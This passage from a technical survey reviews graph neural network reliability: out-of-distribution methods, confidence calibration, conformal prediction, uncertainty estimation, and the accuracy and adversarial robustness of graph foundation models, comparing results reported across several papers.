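Recent papers report larger gains than GOOD found. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues introduced IDG, which extracts the part of a graph with the longest representation. It scored higher than ERM on all 13 shifts in their main comparison. Accuracy rose from 27.8% to 55.3% on the coloured digits and from 63.8% to 82.5% on motif graphs with a new base. Most gains on real molecules and text were between one and eight points. The best-supported of the larger gains is on HIV molecules of a different size, where the AUC rose from 59.2% to 67.4%. That would recover about a third of the loss that Gui and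 colleagues measured, and ERM's scores in the two studies are within a point of each other.

They don't agree on the motif graphs. The table shows accuracy on the same shift, a new base, in the three studies.

| Study | ERM | IRM | VREx | Deep Coral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gui and colleagues | 68.7% | 70.7% | 71.5% | 68.9% |
| Qiu and colleagues | 63.8% | 59.9% | 66.5% | 66.2% |
| Niv and Rabin, GIN | 47.2% | 41.0% | 35.1% | 54.5% |

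ERM's score varies by more than 21 points between studies, more than IDG's gain of 19. VREx beat ERM by about three points in two studies and scored 12 points lower in the third. The studies differ in architecture, settings and choice of validation data, so a gain on this dataset is weak evidence that a method is better than ERM unless the same team tuned ERM as carefully as the new method.

When Qiu and colleagues removed IDG's central idea, the term that rewards long representations, accuracy on the coloured digits fell only from 55.3% to 49.6%, and about four-fifths of the gain over ERM remained. DIR and GIL, older methods that also extract part of the graph, scored 26.2% and 27.1% in the same paper, so much of IDG's success must come from other parts of its design or training. The paper's two tables also give different scores for IDG on motif graphs with a new base, 82.5% and 77.8%. All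 the main results are averages of only three runs.

In *Improving Graph Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Causality*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined whether two earlier methods, LECI and CIGA, find the part of a graph that determines the label. LECI, from the team behind GOOD, gives each edge a weight that should be near 1 if the edge belongs to that part and near 0 if it doesn't. On HIV molecules with new cores, it gave all 166,694 edges in the test set the same weight, 0.71, so it selected nothing. On the same molecules, the part that CIGA extracts and the remainder predicted the label equally well, and on a dataset of tweets the remainder did slightly better.

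LECI was nevertheless the most accurate method of this type that Xu and colleagues compared. Its training may help in some other way, but its results on real molecules aren't evidence that it has found a stable cause. Xu and colleagues were arguing for a rival method and tested only a few datasets, so the failure may not be general.

A fair test would also apply new methods to better architectures. IDG's 55.3% on the coloured digits is well below the 87.0% that GPS reached with ordinary training. In Niv and Rabin's experiments, special methods beat ERM in 12 of 24 comparisons with GIN but in only five of 24 with GPS, where the largest gain was 2.2 points. Some methods greatly reduced accuracy, such as Mixup, which lowered that of GPS on the coloured digits from 87.0% to 56.4%.

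## Can a graph model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

After calibration with labelled examples, a GNN's confidence is a fairly good guide to its accuracy on familiar data. It can still be badly wrong after a distribution shift, and methods for correcting it without new labels aren't yet reliable.

### Measuring and correcting confidence

A classifier turns its class scores into probabilities, and its confidence is the highest of them. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the $N$ test predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

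$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 70% confidence and gets 51 right (85%), and makes 40 at 90% confidence and gets 38 right (95%). Its ECE is $0.6 \times 15 + 0.4 \times 5 = 11$ percentage points.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right predictions from wrong ones. If a model is right 80% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 80%, its ECE is zero, but its confidence is no help in choosing which predictions to check.

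The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides every class score by one number $T$ before converting the scores to probabilities. Developers choose $T$ using labelled examples kept out of training. If there are two classes and their scores differ by 2.2, the confidence is 90%. With $T = 2$ it falls to 75%, and with $T = 0.5$ it rises to 99%. The top class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

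### Too little confidence on familiar data

Image classifiers are usually over-confident. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration*, found that GCNs and graph attention networks were under-confident on four citation graphs, with accuracy higher than confidence in most bins. On Cora, with 20 labels per class, a GCN had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 13.5 points, which temperature scaling reduced to 4.9.

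Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, saw the same under-confidence on most of seven graphs, while an image classifier they trained for comparison was over-confident. On a network of physics co-authors, the GNNs were already well calibrated. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain the under-confidence.

Under-confidence leaves good predictions unused, for example when a system sends every prediction below 90% confidence to a human reviewer. It also hinders self-training, which reuses only a model's most confident predictions as labels. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Cora, self-training reached 82.3% accuracy, and 82.7% when they applied temperature scaling first.

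### A separate temperature for each node

Temperature scaling gives two nodes with identical class scores the same confidence, even if one agrees with its neighbours and the other doesn't. CaGCN, by Wang and colleagues, instead uses a second GCN to calculate a temperature for each node from the class scores around it. This slightly raised the accuracy of self-training, to 83.1%.

Hsu and colleagues found larger calibration errors at nodes that were less confident than their neighbours, disagreed with them, or were far from any training node. Their method, GATS, starts from one overall temperature and adjusts it for each node using these factors, giving more weight to neighbours with similar class scores. The table shows their ECE results for a GCN, in percentage points.

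| Graph | Uncorrected | One temperature | CaGCN | GATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13.0 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Citeseer | 10.7 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Amazon Computers | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Co-authors in computer science | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| CoraFull | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 3.8 |

On Cora, a single temperature removes most of the calibration error, and GATS's further reduction of 0.3 points is well within the variation between runs. The gain from GATS is clearer on CoraFull, a larger citation graph. CaGCN sometimes did worse than no correction.

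*Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation* (2026) lists eight graph-specific corrections of this kind. One of them, *HoTS* (Tae, Hwang and Lee, 2026), has a theoretical basis in the CSBM, where the right temperature falls as a node's local homophily rises. In a two-class graph with ten neighbours per node, the formula gives a node with local homophily 0.7 a temperature 1.8 times that of a node with 0.9. The method estimates local homophily with a small GCN because the true value depends on unknown labels.

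Averaged over 18 datasets, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 11.4 points without correction, 6.0 with a single temperature, 5.4 with CaGCN and 4.8 with HoTS. Nearly three-quarters of HoTS's improvement over a single temperature came from three small graphs of university web pages, where HoTS still had an ECE of around 15 points.

Tae and colleagues also tested whether better calibration helps a user decide which predictions to reject. Discarding the 30% of nodes with the lowest confidence raised average accuracy from 67.4% to 73.6% with no correction, 73.7% with one temperature and 73.8% with HoTS. Raw confidence therefore ranks predictions about as well as corrected confidence. Calibration mainly matters when someone needs the actual probability, for instance to weigh the consequences of a mistake.

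### Confidence after a shift

All these corrections use labels from data that resembles the training data. Bahi worked out what happens when a model calibrated on such data is applied to a graph with different homophily.

In the two-class CSBM, a linear model averages the neighbours' features and produces a score $t$. Its distribution is approximately normal, with mean $m$ for one class, $-m$ for the other, and variance $v$ for both. Comparing the two normal curves at $t$ gives odds of $e^{2mt/v}$ in favour of the predicted class. With $k = 2m/v$ and the logistic function $s(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, this means that for a positive score

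$$\text{confidence} = s(t), \qquad \text{probability of being right} = s(kt)$$

The model is calibrated if $k = 1$, over-confident if $k$ is lower and under-confident if it is higher. If calibration made $k = 1$ at homophily $h$, then at a new homophily $h'$

$$k = \frac{(2h'-1)\,\big(1+4h(1-h)\rho\big)}{(2h-1)\,\big(1+4h'(1-h')\rho\big)}, \qquad \rho = \frac{r^2}{\sigma^2}$$

For the earlier example with $r = \sigma = 1$, a fall in homophily from 0.8 to 0.6 cuts the signal to a third and raises the variance by a fifth. The formula gives $k = (0.2 \times 1.64)/(0.6 \times 1.96) = 0.279$. A confidence of 90% corresponds to a score of 2.197. Since $s(0.279 \times 2.197) = 0.649$, the model is right only about 65% of the time when its confidence is 90%.

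| Homophily at use | $k$ | Accuracy at 90% confidence | Correct temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.61 | 97% | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 79% | 1.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 65% | 3.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 50% | None |
| 0.4 | −0.28 | 35% | None |

The correct temperature is $1/k$. At a homophily of 0.5 or below, no temperature is correct, because the links are uninformative or misleading and a positive temperature can't change the predicted class.

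In the ten-neighbour example, when homophily drops from 0.8 to 0.6, accuracy falls to 67% but average confidence falls only from 93% to about 86%. The model is therefore overconfident, even though its confidence has fallen.

Noisier features always lead to over-confidence in this model. If homophily stays at 0.8 and the variance of the feature noise doubles, $k$ falls to 0.62, and the model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 90%.

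Bahi proves that one temperature is enough if $k$ is the same for every node, and concludes that node-wise corrections can help only when the shift affects nodes differently. This doesn't contradict Tae and colleagues, whose analysis lets homophily vary between nodes. The condition is also hard to meet, because few real graphs have nodes with nearly equal numbers of neighbours. The variance $v$ is inversely proportional to the number of neighbours, so $k$ is directly proportional to that number. If a model is calibrated for nodes with ten neighbours, a node with 20 has $k = 2$ and is right 99% of the time at 90% confidence, even without any shift.

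In simulations with a range of homophily and noise levels, the predicted temperatures differed from the best ones by 0.11 on average.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Choosing the right temperature after a shift requires knowing how accurate the model now is. Bahi's method, STAC, tries to estimate this from unlabelled data in two ways. It counts the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold set on the original data, and it measures how often predictions agree after small random changes to the features and links. STAC then takes the lower of the two estimates and picks the temperature at which average confidence matches that estimate.

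On synthetic graphs with noisier features, where accuracy had fallen to 61%, STAC reduced the ECE from 20.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Fitting a temperature to the original data reduced it only to 19.1. STAC failed on five real graphs with added feature noise. The table gives the ECE in percentage points, and the last column shows the result when the temperature is chosen using labels from the noisy graph.

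| Graph | Homophily | Uncorrected | Original temperature | STAC | Temperature from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | 0.05 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 2.2 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.38 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 43.2 | 2.4 |
| Tolokers | 0.59 | 13.2 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 1.5 |
| Minesweeper | 0.68 | 12.3 | 7.2 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| Questions | 0.84 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

STAC was worse than no correction on all five graphs, and worse than the original temperature on four. On Amazon-ratings, it estimated accuracy at 81% when the true accuracy was 38%. Bahi reports this failure and says the main unsolved problem is estimating accuracy without labels.

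The earlier CSBM example in which homophily falls from 0.8 to 0.2 shows why a drop in accuracy is hard to detect. Accuracy collapses but the overall distribution of confidence stays the same, so no estimate based on confidence alone can detect the change. Checking whether slightly altered copies agree doesn't help either, because the model applies the wrong rule consistently. An estimator would need other evidence, such as whether linked nodes still have similar features.

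The last column of the table is more encouraging. One well-chosen temperature brought the ECE below 2.5 points on every graph, and also worked when Bahi rewired some of the links. Because only one number has to be fitted, a modest sample of new labels may be enough in practice. Both shifts were artificial, though, and real ones may affect some nodes much more than others.

### Sets of labels instead of one

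Conformal prediction gives each node a set of possible labels, chosen so that the set contains the true label at a rate fixed in advance, such as 90%. It works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one.

Suppose we have 99 labelled nodes that the model didn't train on. We score each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to its true label, then take the 90th smallest score, say 0.7. For a new node, we form a set of every label whose score is at most 0.7, which means every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives three labels probabilities of 55%, 35% and 10%, the set contains the first two.

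The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 scores and the score of the new node's true label is equally likely. The new score then has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest of the 100, in which case the true label is in the set.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks*, proved that this holds on a graph in the transductive setting, even though each prediction depends on other nodes. Training in this setting already includes all the unlabelled nodes. If the calibration nodes are then drawn from these at random, the choice doesn't affect the model or any of the scores, so the calibration scores are a fair sample. For tasks on whole graphs, *On the Temperature of Bayesian Graph Neural Networks for Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that it is enough for the graphs to be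 independent draws from one distribution.

A set that contains every label is always right but useless, so size matters too. CF-GNN, the method of Huang and colleagues, trains a second GNN to adjust the probabilities so that the sets become smaller. With a target of 95%, it achieved 95% coverage on all eight classification graphs. Temperature scaling, CaGCN and GATS don't have this guarantee. When the researchers built sets from their probabilities by adding labels until the total reached 95%, coverage on PubMed was only 90%. CF-GNN's sets were also much smaller than those of ordinary conformal prediction:

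| Graph | Labels per set, ordinary | Labels per set, CF-GNN |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3.80 | 1.76 |
| CiteSeer | 3.86 | 0.99 |
| PubMed | 1.60 | 1.29 |
| Amazon Computers | 3.56 | 1.81 |

An average of 0.99 labels per set means that some sets were empty. The comparison also overstates CF-GNN's advantage, because GATS needed only 1.82 labels per set on Cora once the researchers had tuned it to reach 95% coverage. They tuned it using the test labels, which wouldn't be available in practice.

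The guarantee applies to the average over all nodes, not to each group of nodes. When Huang and colleagues grouped Cora's nodes by PageRank, ordinary conformal prediction covered only 78% of the worst group. CF-GNN covered 94%, although the theory doesn't guarantee this.

### What breaks the guarantee

New nodes can break exchangeability even if they come from the same source as the old ones. *Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that later nodes can have earlier nodes as neighbours when they arrive. They also send messages to the calibration nodes, which changes those nodes' scores. *Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2024) restores the guarantee when the nodes or edges are exchangeable, so that their order of arrival carries no information. That assumption fails if new nodes differ systematically from old ones.

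In *Graph-Localized Coverage for Conformal Prediction on Inductive Graphs*, Xu, Lu and Giannakis (2026) trained a GraphSAGE model on about a tenth of each graph, froze it, and added the other nodes one at a time. The target coverage was 90%. DAPS and SNAPS are conformal methods designed mainly for the transductive setting.

| Graph | Classes | DAPS: coverage, labels per set | SNAPS | GLocalCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
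| Cora | 7 | 76.6%, 1.9 | 78.3%, 1.8 | 90.2%, 2.5 |
| CiteSeer | 6 | 73.4%, 2.1 | 76.7%, 2.0 | 90.0%, 3.0 |
| arXiv | 40 | 86.5%, 6.2 | 86.1%, 6.1 | 90.0%, 10.6 |

Only the arXiv papers arrived in order of publication year. Cora and CiteSeer used a random order, so a trend over time can't explain the shortfall there. *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification* (2022) presents NAPS, a method designed for new nodes that calibrates on nodes near each one. A version of NAPS had the opposite problem on CiteSeer, where it covered 100% of nodes by including almost all six labels every time.

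GLocalCP, Xu and colleagues' method, adjusts its threshold after each prediction. With a 90% target, the threshold rises by nine units when a prediction set misses the true label and falls by one when the set contains it, so it settles only when about one set in ten misses. A further adjustment applies mainly to nodes with similar representations, which keeps errors from concentrating in one part of the graph. The coverage guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, but the method needs the true label after every prediction. That is realistic for next-day forecasts, but much less so for fraud, which investigators may take months to confirm. The guarantee would also hold for a useless model, but its prediction sets would grow.

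For graphs that change over time, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) derives how far coverage can fall short of its target, and weights the calibration scores to reduce that shortfall. Park, Song and Lim (2026), in *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks*, avoid calibration data by training a GNN to predict both a number and the width of an interval around it. Across 19 datasets, their intervals had 22% higher coverage on average than those of competing methods and were half as wide. Their proof doesn't require exchangeability, but it assumes that the predicted values and widths approach the correct ones as the data grow, which a distribution shift could easily prevent.

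An attack also breaks exchangeability, because the attacker alters the test node's surroundings and not those of the calibration nodes. If the calibration data are clean, a possible remedy is to use randomised smoothing and lower the cutoff for including a label. In the earlier example with a flip probability of 0.2, one changed edge can reduce a label's share of the votes to no less than a quarter of its original value. If the ordinary rule includes every label with at least 30% of the votes, lowering the cutoff to 7.5% preserves the guarantee against one change. The lower cutoff produces larger sets, and their size rises quickly with the number of changes the guarantee must cover.

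### Noisy data or unfamiliar data

A prediction can be uncertain because the evidence is ambiguous or because the training data contained nothing similar. More training data helps only with the second cause, and a 50% probability alone doesn't show which cause applies.

An ensemble of separately trained GNNs can. If $p_1, \dots, p_M$ are the members' predicted probabilities and $H$ is entropy, their disagreement is

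$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i H(p_i)$$

If every ensemble member gives two classes 50% each, the disagreement is $0.69 - 0.69 = 0$, and the uncertainty comes from the data. If half the members are 99% sure of one class and half are 99% sure of the other, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement is $0.69 - 0.06 = 0.63$, which suggests an unfamiliar case.

Training many models takes a lot of compute, so Xu and colleagues use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off. When GLocalCP used the disagreement between runs to decide which nodes needed larger sets of labels, the average set on arXiv shrank from 13.9 labels to 10.6 with about the same coverage.

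Disagreement can fail in the same way as label-free accuracy estimates. If every ensemble member learned from a homophilous graph that neighbours share a class, they can all make the same confident errors when that stops being true. Entropy from a single GCN also failed to identify shifted nodes on some of the structural splits described earlier.

A Graph Posterior Network instead counts evidence. It estimates how common each node's features are among the training examples of each class and expresses the result as a number of imaginary observations, $\beta_{u,c}$ for node $u$ and class $c$. It then spreads these counts along the links:

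$$\alpha_{v,c} = 1 + \sum_u \Pi_{vu}\,\beta_{u,c}$$

where $\Pi_{vu}$ is the weight of node $u$'s evidence for node $v$, based on random walks. The probability of class $c$ is its share of the total. Counts of 51 and 51 give two classes 50% each on plenty of conflicting evidence, which indicates noisy data. Counts of 1.5 and 1.5 give the same probabilities on almost no evidence, which indicates an unfamiliar node.

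Spreading the counts lets well-understood neighbours support a node with unusual features, but false links can then make an unfamiliar node look well supported. Park and colleagues classify this method as Bayesian, and add that Bayesian methods often scale poorly and are sensitive to their starting assumptions.

G-ΔUQ, from 2024, was designed for distribution shift. It represents each input as a randomly chosen reference point plus the input's difference from that point, and trains one GNN to predict from the pair. Different reference points give different predictions for the same input, and the method lowers its confidence when those predictions vary widely. According to Bahi, G-ΔUQ consistently had a lower ECE on shifted data than Monte Carlo dropout or ordinary temperature scaling, and the same study found that more expressive GNNs don't necessarily have more trustworthy confidence estimates.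 G-ΔUQ requires retraining, so it can't be applied to a model already in use. Bahi suggests that its uncertainty estimates might supply the accuracy figure that STAC lacks, but hasn't tested the combination.

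## Are pre-trained graph foundation models more reliable?

Developers pre-train a graph foundation model on many graphs so that it can work on new ones with little or no further training. These models often beat GNNs trained from scratch when there is only one labelled example per class, but much of the advantage disappears with five. There is little evidence that they resist attacks better.

### How the models work

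Graphs from different sources have different features. A paper in the Cora citation graph has 1,433 word indicators, while an atom has a few chemical properties, so the same trained weights can't take both as input. Developers therefore convert all features to vectors of one length. Some models, such as SAMGPT, compress each graph's features with the singular value decomposition, for example to 50 numbers per node, but the first number may still mean something different on a citation graph than on a shopping graph. Other models use a language model to turn a written description of each node into a vector, so similar descriptions get similar vectors whichever graph they come from.

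Pre-training usually needs no labels. The model might learn to predict which links exist, for instance. Its weights then stay fixed, and a developer adapts it to a new graph with a few labelled examples. In prompt tuning, this means learning a short vector $b$ that adjusts each node's features $x$ or representation $h$:

$$x' = x + b \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h \odot b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry.

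Many models learn such prompts during pre-training, and *GFMate* (Jiang, Qiu and Huang, 2026) argues that this ties the prompts to the original graphs. Its method learns prompts only on the new graph. It also uses the unlabelled nodes, by training the model to rule out the class that each node resembles least. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15%, ruling out the last is safer than accepting the first. With two classes, as in fraud detection, ruling out one means accepting the other, so this advantage disappears.

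### Should varied pre-training help?

Bahi's survey of applications gives the main argument that pre-trained models are more reliable, which is that a model trained on enough varied graphs might learn representations that still work under distribution shifts where a narrowly trained model fails.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* that one model for all graphs is less certain to work than one for all text. Graphs differ greatly in their features, sizes and recurring patterns, and in the type of model that suits them. Pre-training on one kind of graph can worsen results on another, which researchers call negative transfer. Differences in homophily are one reason. No fixed rule about whether linked nodes are alike holds for both citation and fraud graphs, so the model has to infer the right rule from the few labelled examples.

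### Eight models on 33 datasets

The broadest test so far is a benchmark from March 2026. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models*, tested eight models on 33 datasets. They separated a graph's topic, such as citations or molecules, from its format, such as whether it has several types of node, changes over time or includes text. There were four settings:

- **Unseen graphs:** pre-train on 20 datasets with varied topics and formats, then test on the other 13.
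- **Seen graphs:** use the same pre-training, then test on graphs from those 20 datasets.
- **New topics:** pre-train on three citation graphs, then test mostly on other topics.
- **New formats:** pre-train on six datasets in a plain format, then test on other formats.

The table shows accuracy for classifying nodes in unseen graphs, averaged over 250 runs. "From scratch" is the better of two models without pre-training, a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT).

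| Graph | From scratch, 1 label per class | Best foundation model, 1 label | From scratch, 5 labels | Best foundation model, 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (medical papers) | 48.6% | 53.6% | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| ogbn-mag (papers, 349 classes) | 5.8% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 11.9% |
| Wikipedia (banned editors) | 48.0% | 56.5% | 48.1% | 58.1% |
| Actor (types of actor) | 26.5% | 31.7% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
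| Chameleon (web page traffic) | 26.7% | 28.7% | 35.7% | 37.9% |
| Products (shopping) | 22.1% | 22.7% | 43.7% | 31.2% |
| T-Finance (suspicious accounts) | 53.9% | 63.0% | 59.1% | 69.1% |
| DGraph (loan fraud) | 33.5% | 39.6% | 41.2% | 43.5% |
| ogbn-proteins (protein functions) | 51.5% | 52.3% | 51.8% | 54.5% |

With one label per class, the best foundation model led on all nine graphs, by 0.1 to 9.2 points. With five labels, the lead disappeared on PubMed, and the GAT led by 12 points on Products. The two largest leads with one label were on Wikipedia and T-Finance. Both tasks have two classes, so the GNNs trained from scratch scored about as well as random guessing.

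Picking the best of eight models after the test also makes them look better than they would in practice, because a user has to choose one in advance. SAMGPT, the most consistent model, beat both GNNs on eight of the nine graphs with one label per class, but on only five graphs with five labels per class. Yu and Fang, who worked on the benchmark, also helped to develop SAMGPT. The foundation models did worse at classifying links. On Wiki, a large graph of facts, a GCN with five labels per class scored 21.5% and the best foundation model scored 15.2%.

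Foundation models didn't always have an advantage on graphs they had seen during pre-training. With five labels per class on Cora, the best foundation model scored 64.4%, compared with 69.9% for a GCN and 72.8% for GraphPrompt pre-trained on Cora alone. On ACM, a citation graph with several types of node, the best foundation model scored 80.2%, compared with 86.8% for HeCo, which was designed for such graphs. But on graphs that change over time and on heterophilous graphs, the best foundation models matched or beat pre-training methods designed for those formats.

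Pre-training on more topics usually helped. In five of the seven topics, at least half of the comparisons favoured the varied mixture over citation graphs alone. But the mixture also contained far more datasets, so variety may not be the only reason. Similarity between the pre-training and test topics did not reliably predict performance. On PCBA, a collection of molecules, MDGPT scored 62.5% after pre-training on citation graphs and 55.5% after pre-training on the mixture, even though the mixture included molecules.

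Pre-training on more graph formats helped on heterophilous graphs, graphs with labelled relations and graphs with text, but tended to reduce performance on graphs that change over time or have several types of node. On Wikipedia, seven of the eight models did better after pre-training on plain graphs only.

In all four settings, the labelled examples came at random from the same graph as the test nodes. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model adapts to a new graph, but not how well it performs when that graph later changes. GraphLand's split by time does test this, and four foundation models did badly on it.

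### When does transfer succeed?

Zhu and colleagues worked out how much a fixed model's output can change between two graphs. They treat each kind of graph as a graphon, a function $W(u,v)$ that gives the strength of the link between any two points $u$ and $v$ from 0 to 1. To make a graph with $n$ nodes, one picks $n$ random points and links each pair with the strength that $W$ gives. For two graphs made from two graphons, they prove that

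$$\text{change in output} \;\le\; C\,\big(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_{\text{gra}} + \varepsilon_2\big)$$

The terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ measure how far each graph is from its graphon, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gra}}$ measures how far apart the graphons are once their points are matched. $C$ depends on how sensitive the model and its positional encodings are.

The limits on $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so going from 128 nodes to 2,048 cuts them to about a quarter. Graph size has no effect on $\varepsilon_{\text{gra}}$. If one graphon links every pair with strength 0.3 and the other with strength 0.5, the distance between them is 0.2 however large the graphs are. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a large distance doesn't prove that transfer will fail.

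Zhu and colleagues tested these effects on eight kinds of synthetic graph. They trained the model to identify each graph's kind, using graphs of 128 to 1,024 nodes. It misclassified fewer than 5% of test graphs, even though some had 2,048 nodes. They then altered the graphons used to generate half of the test graphs. Errors rose sharply on the altered kinds but barely changed on the rest.

They conclude that new kinds of graph need not be difficult at familiar sizes, but are much harder when they are also larger. This conclusion comes from the experiment, since the theorem only adds its terms together and so doesn't predict a combined effect. It is tentative because the reported results separate familiar kinds of graph from altered ones, but don't also separate them by size.

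In theory, adding larger graphs to the training data should help, but the results are mixed. Training mostly on large graphs made the model worse on small ones. Adding 1% of larger synthetic graphs to each of three real collections lowered the error on one from 43.8% to 40.7%, left another unchanged and raised the third from 41.1% to 43.7%. The proofs also cover only dense graphs without node features, whereas in Cora only about 0.15% of node pairs are linked.

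### Random damage and standard attacks

Random damage only moderately reduces the accuracy of at least one foundation model. *Learning Graph Foundation Models on Riemannian Graph-of-Graphs* (Liu, Ding and Xie, 2026) tests its model, R-GFM, with half of the edges removed at random. R-GFM's accuracy fell from 52.7% to 46.9%, and the best competitor scored about 41%. Blanking the features of half the nodes gave similar results, with 46.8% for R-GFM and 41.8% for the best competitor. R-GFM was also the most accurate model on every intact graph in the paper's main comparison, so its lead on damaged graphs isn't all due to robustness. Removing edges is also a mild test, because it never adds a misleading link.

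*SA²GFM* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also tested models against Nettack attacks. On WikiCS, with five labels per class and three changes per target, a GCN scored 33.8%, an earlier foundation model, MDGFM, scored 50.1%, and the paper's own model, SA²GFM, scored 53.3%. The main results don't include scores on the unaltered graph, so some of SA²GFM's 20-point lead over the GCN may just come from learning better from few labels. Nettack also chooses its changes using a GCN-like model, so it is a harder test for a GCN than for the other two models.

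### Attacks on the shared representation

A foundation model converts every graph into the same kind of representation, so a weakness in that representation could affect every domain that uses the model. In *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, Kumar and Mishra (July 2026) tested this on six public models. The table shows the share of a model's original performance that they removed by editing real inputs.

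| Model | What the attacker edits | Average loss | Largest loss on any dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAny | Node features | 76% | 98% |
| OFA | Descriptions of the classes | 59% | 63% |
| ZeroG | Descriptions of the classes | 32% | 69% |
| AnyGraph | Edges | 31% | 47% |
| OpenGraph | Edges | 17% | 30% |
| GFT | No input attack available | – | – |

OpenGraph is more vulnerable to attack than the table suggests. Graphs altered by running Metattack and PGD on an ordinary GCN harmed OpenGraph more than the new attack did. Older attacks can therefore still work on a foundation model.

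Kumar and Mishra also changed the representations directly, which a real attacker normally can't do. All six models failed, but so did ordinary GNNs, which collapsed when the change was 48% to 70% as large as the representation itself. GraphAny and AnyGraph collapsed in the same range. Only OpenGraph was clearly more fragile, collapsing at 12%. It builds its representation from a singular value decomposition of the links, and small changes can greatly alter that decomposition when some of its singular values are close together.

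The only evidence that one weakness can affect several domains comes from changing a model's internal representations. Kumar and Mishra computed a single vector on Cora and added it unchanged to the representations of other graphs. When they restricted the vector to 16 directions that the graphs share, it removed 22% of the accuracy on PubMed. An unrestricted vector removed 6%, no more than a random one. They didn't show that any edit to real features, text or links could produce this vector. Cora and PubMed are both citation networks, so the experiment is also weak evidence about transfer between, say, citation and payment networks.

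None of the defences tested withstood an adaptive attack. Rescaling GraphAny's representations cut the loss from 38% to 11%, but an attacker who knew about the rescaling raised it to 39%. Detection was more promising. A test for unusual representations separated attacked inputs from clean ones perfectly on GraphAny and GFT, but its AUC on ZeroG was only 0.66. An attacker could partly evade the test on GraphAny, but only by reducing the damage from 37% to 12%.

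### What text adds

Text can make transfer easier, but a model designed to use text can perform worse if its training graphs had none. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, GFT, which uses a text encoder, scored 53.6% on PubMed after varied pre-training and 45.3% after pre-training without text. SAMGPT, which doesn't use text, scored 49.2% and 50.0%, respectively.

Text should offer some protection against altered edges, because changing a paper's citations doesn't change its abstract. How much it helps a foundation model is unclear. SA²GFM generates a sentence about the cluster each node belongs to and encodes it with BERT, a language model. Shi and colleagues saw the largest drop in accuracy when they removed these sentences, but they removed another component at the same time. The sentences also describe the graph's structure, so an attacker who alters edges may alter the text too.

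The class descriptions in OFA and ZeroG are a new weakness. Both models classify a node by comparing its vector with one made from a written description of each class, so editing one description changes every node's score for that class. Kumar and Mishra's attack kept the new wording close in meaning to the old and still removed more than half of the accuracy on citation graphs. On two social networks, no edit they tried made the predictions worse. An operator would normally write these descriptions, so someone who can only post content or create accounts couldn't carry out this attack.

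## How should a claim of reliability be tested?

Each kind of test supports a different conclusion, so the test has to match the claim.

| Test | What it measures | What a good result shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | Accuracy after random errors in links, features or labels | The model tolerates faults of that kind, at that rate | Rare combinations that an attacker would look for |
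| Worst-case attack | Accuracy after the most damaging change that a search can find | This search does little harm within the budget | Stronger searches and other kinds of change |
| Certificate | The share of predictions that a proof protects | No change within the budget can alter them | Larger budgets, other kinds of change, and usually the model's full robustness |
| Shifted split | Accuracy on a later period, another region or an unusual group of nodes | The model copes with that shift | Shifts absent from past data |
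| Calibration | The gap between confidence and accuracy | Stated probabilities are right on average | Errors in small groups, and later shifts |
| Coverage | How often a set of labels contains the true one | The sets reach their target rate on similar data | Groups below the average, and sets too large to be useful |

A prediction can pass the first test and still fail the second. Suppose that 300 random sets of false links all leave a prediction unchanged. We can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such sets would change it, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. But if there are a billion possible sets, up to ten million of them could still change the prediction, and an attacker needs only one.

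### A benchmark of 453,000 experiments

How an attack is tested can matter as much as the attack itself. In May 2026, Ngo and colleagues published a benchmark to correct faults in earlier evaluations. Papers introducing new attacks had often tested them on models with fixed settings, on a single data split, or on targets chosen without regard to their number of links.

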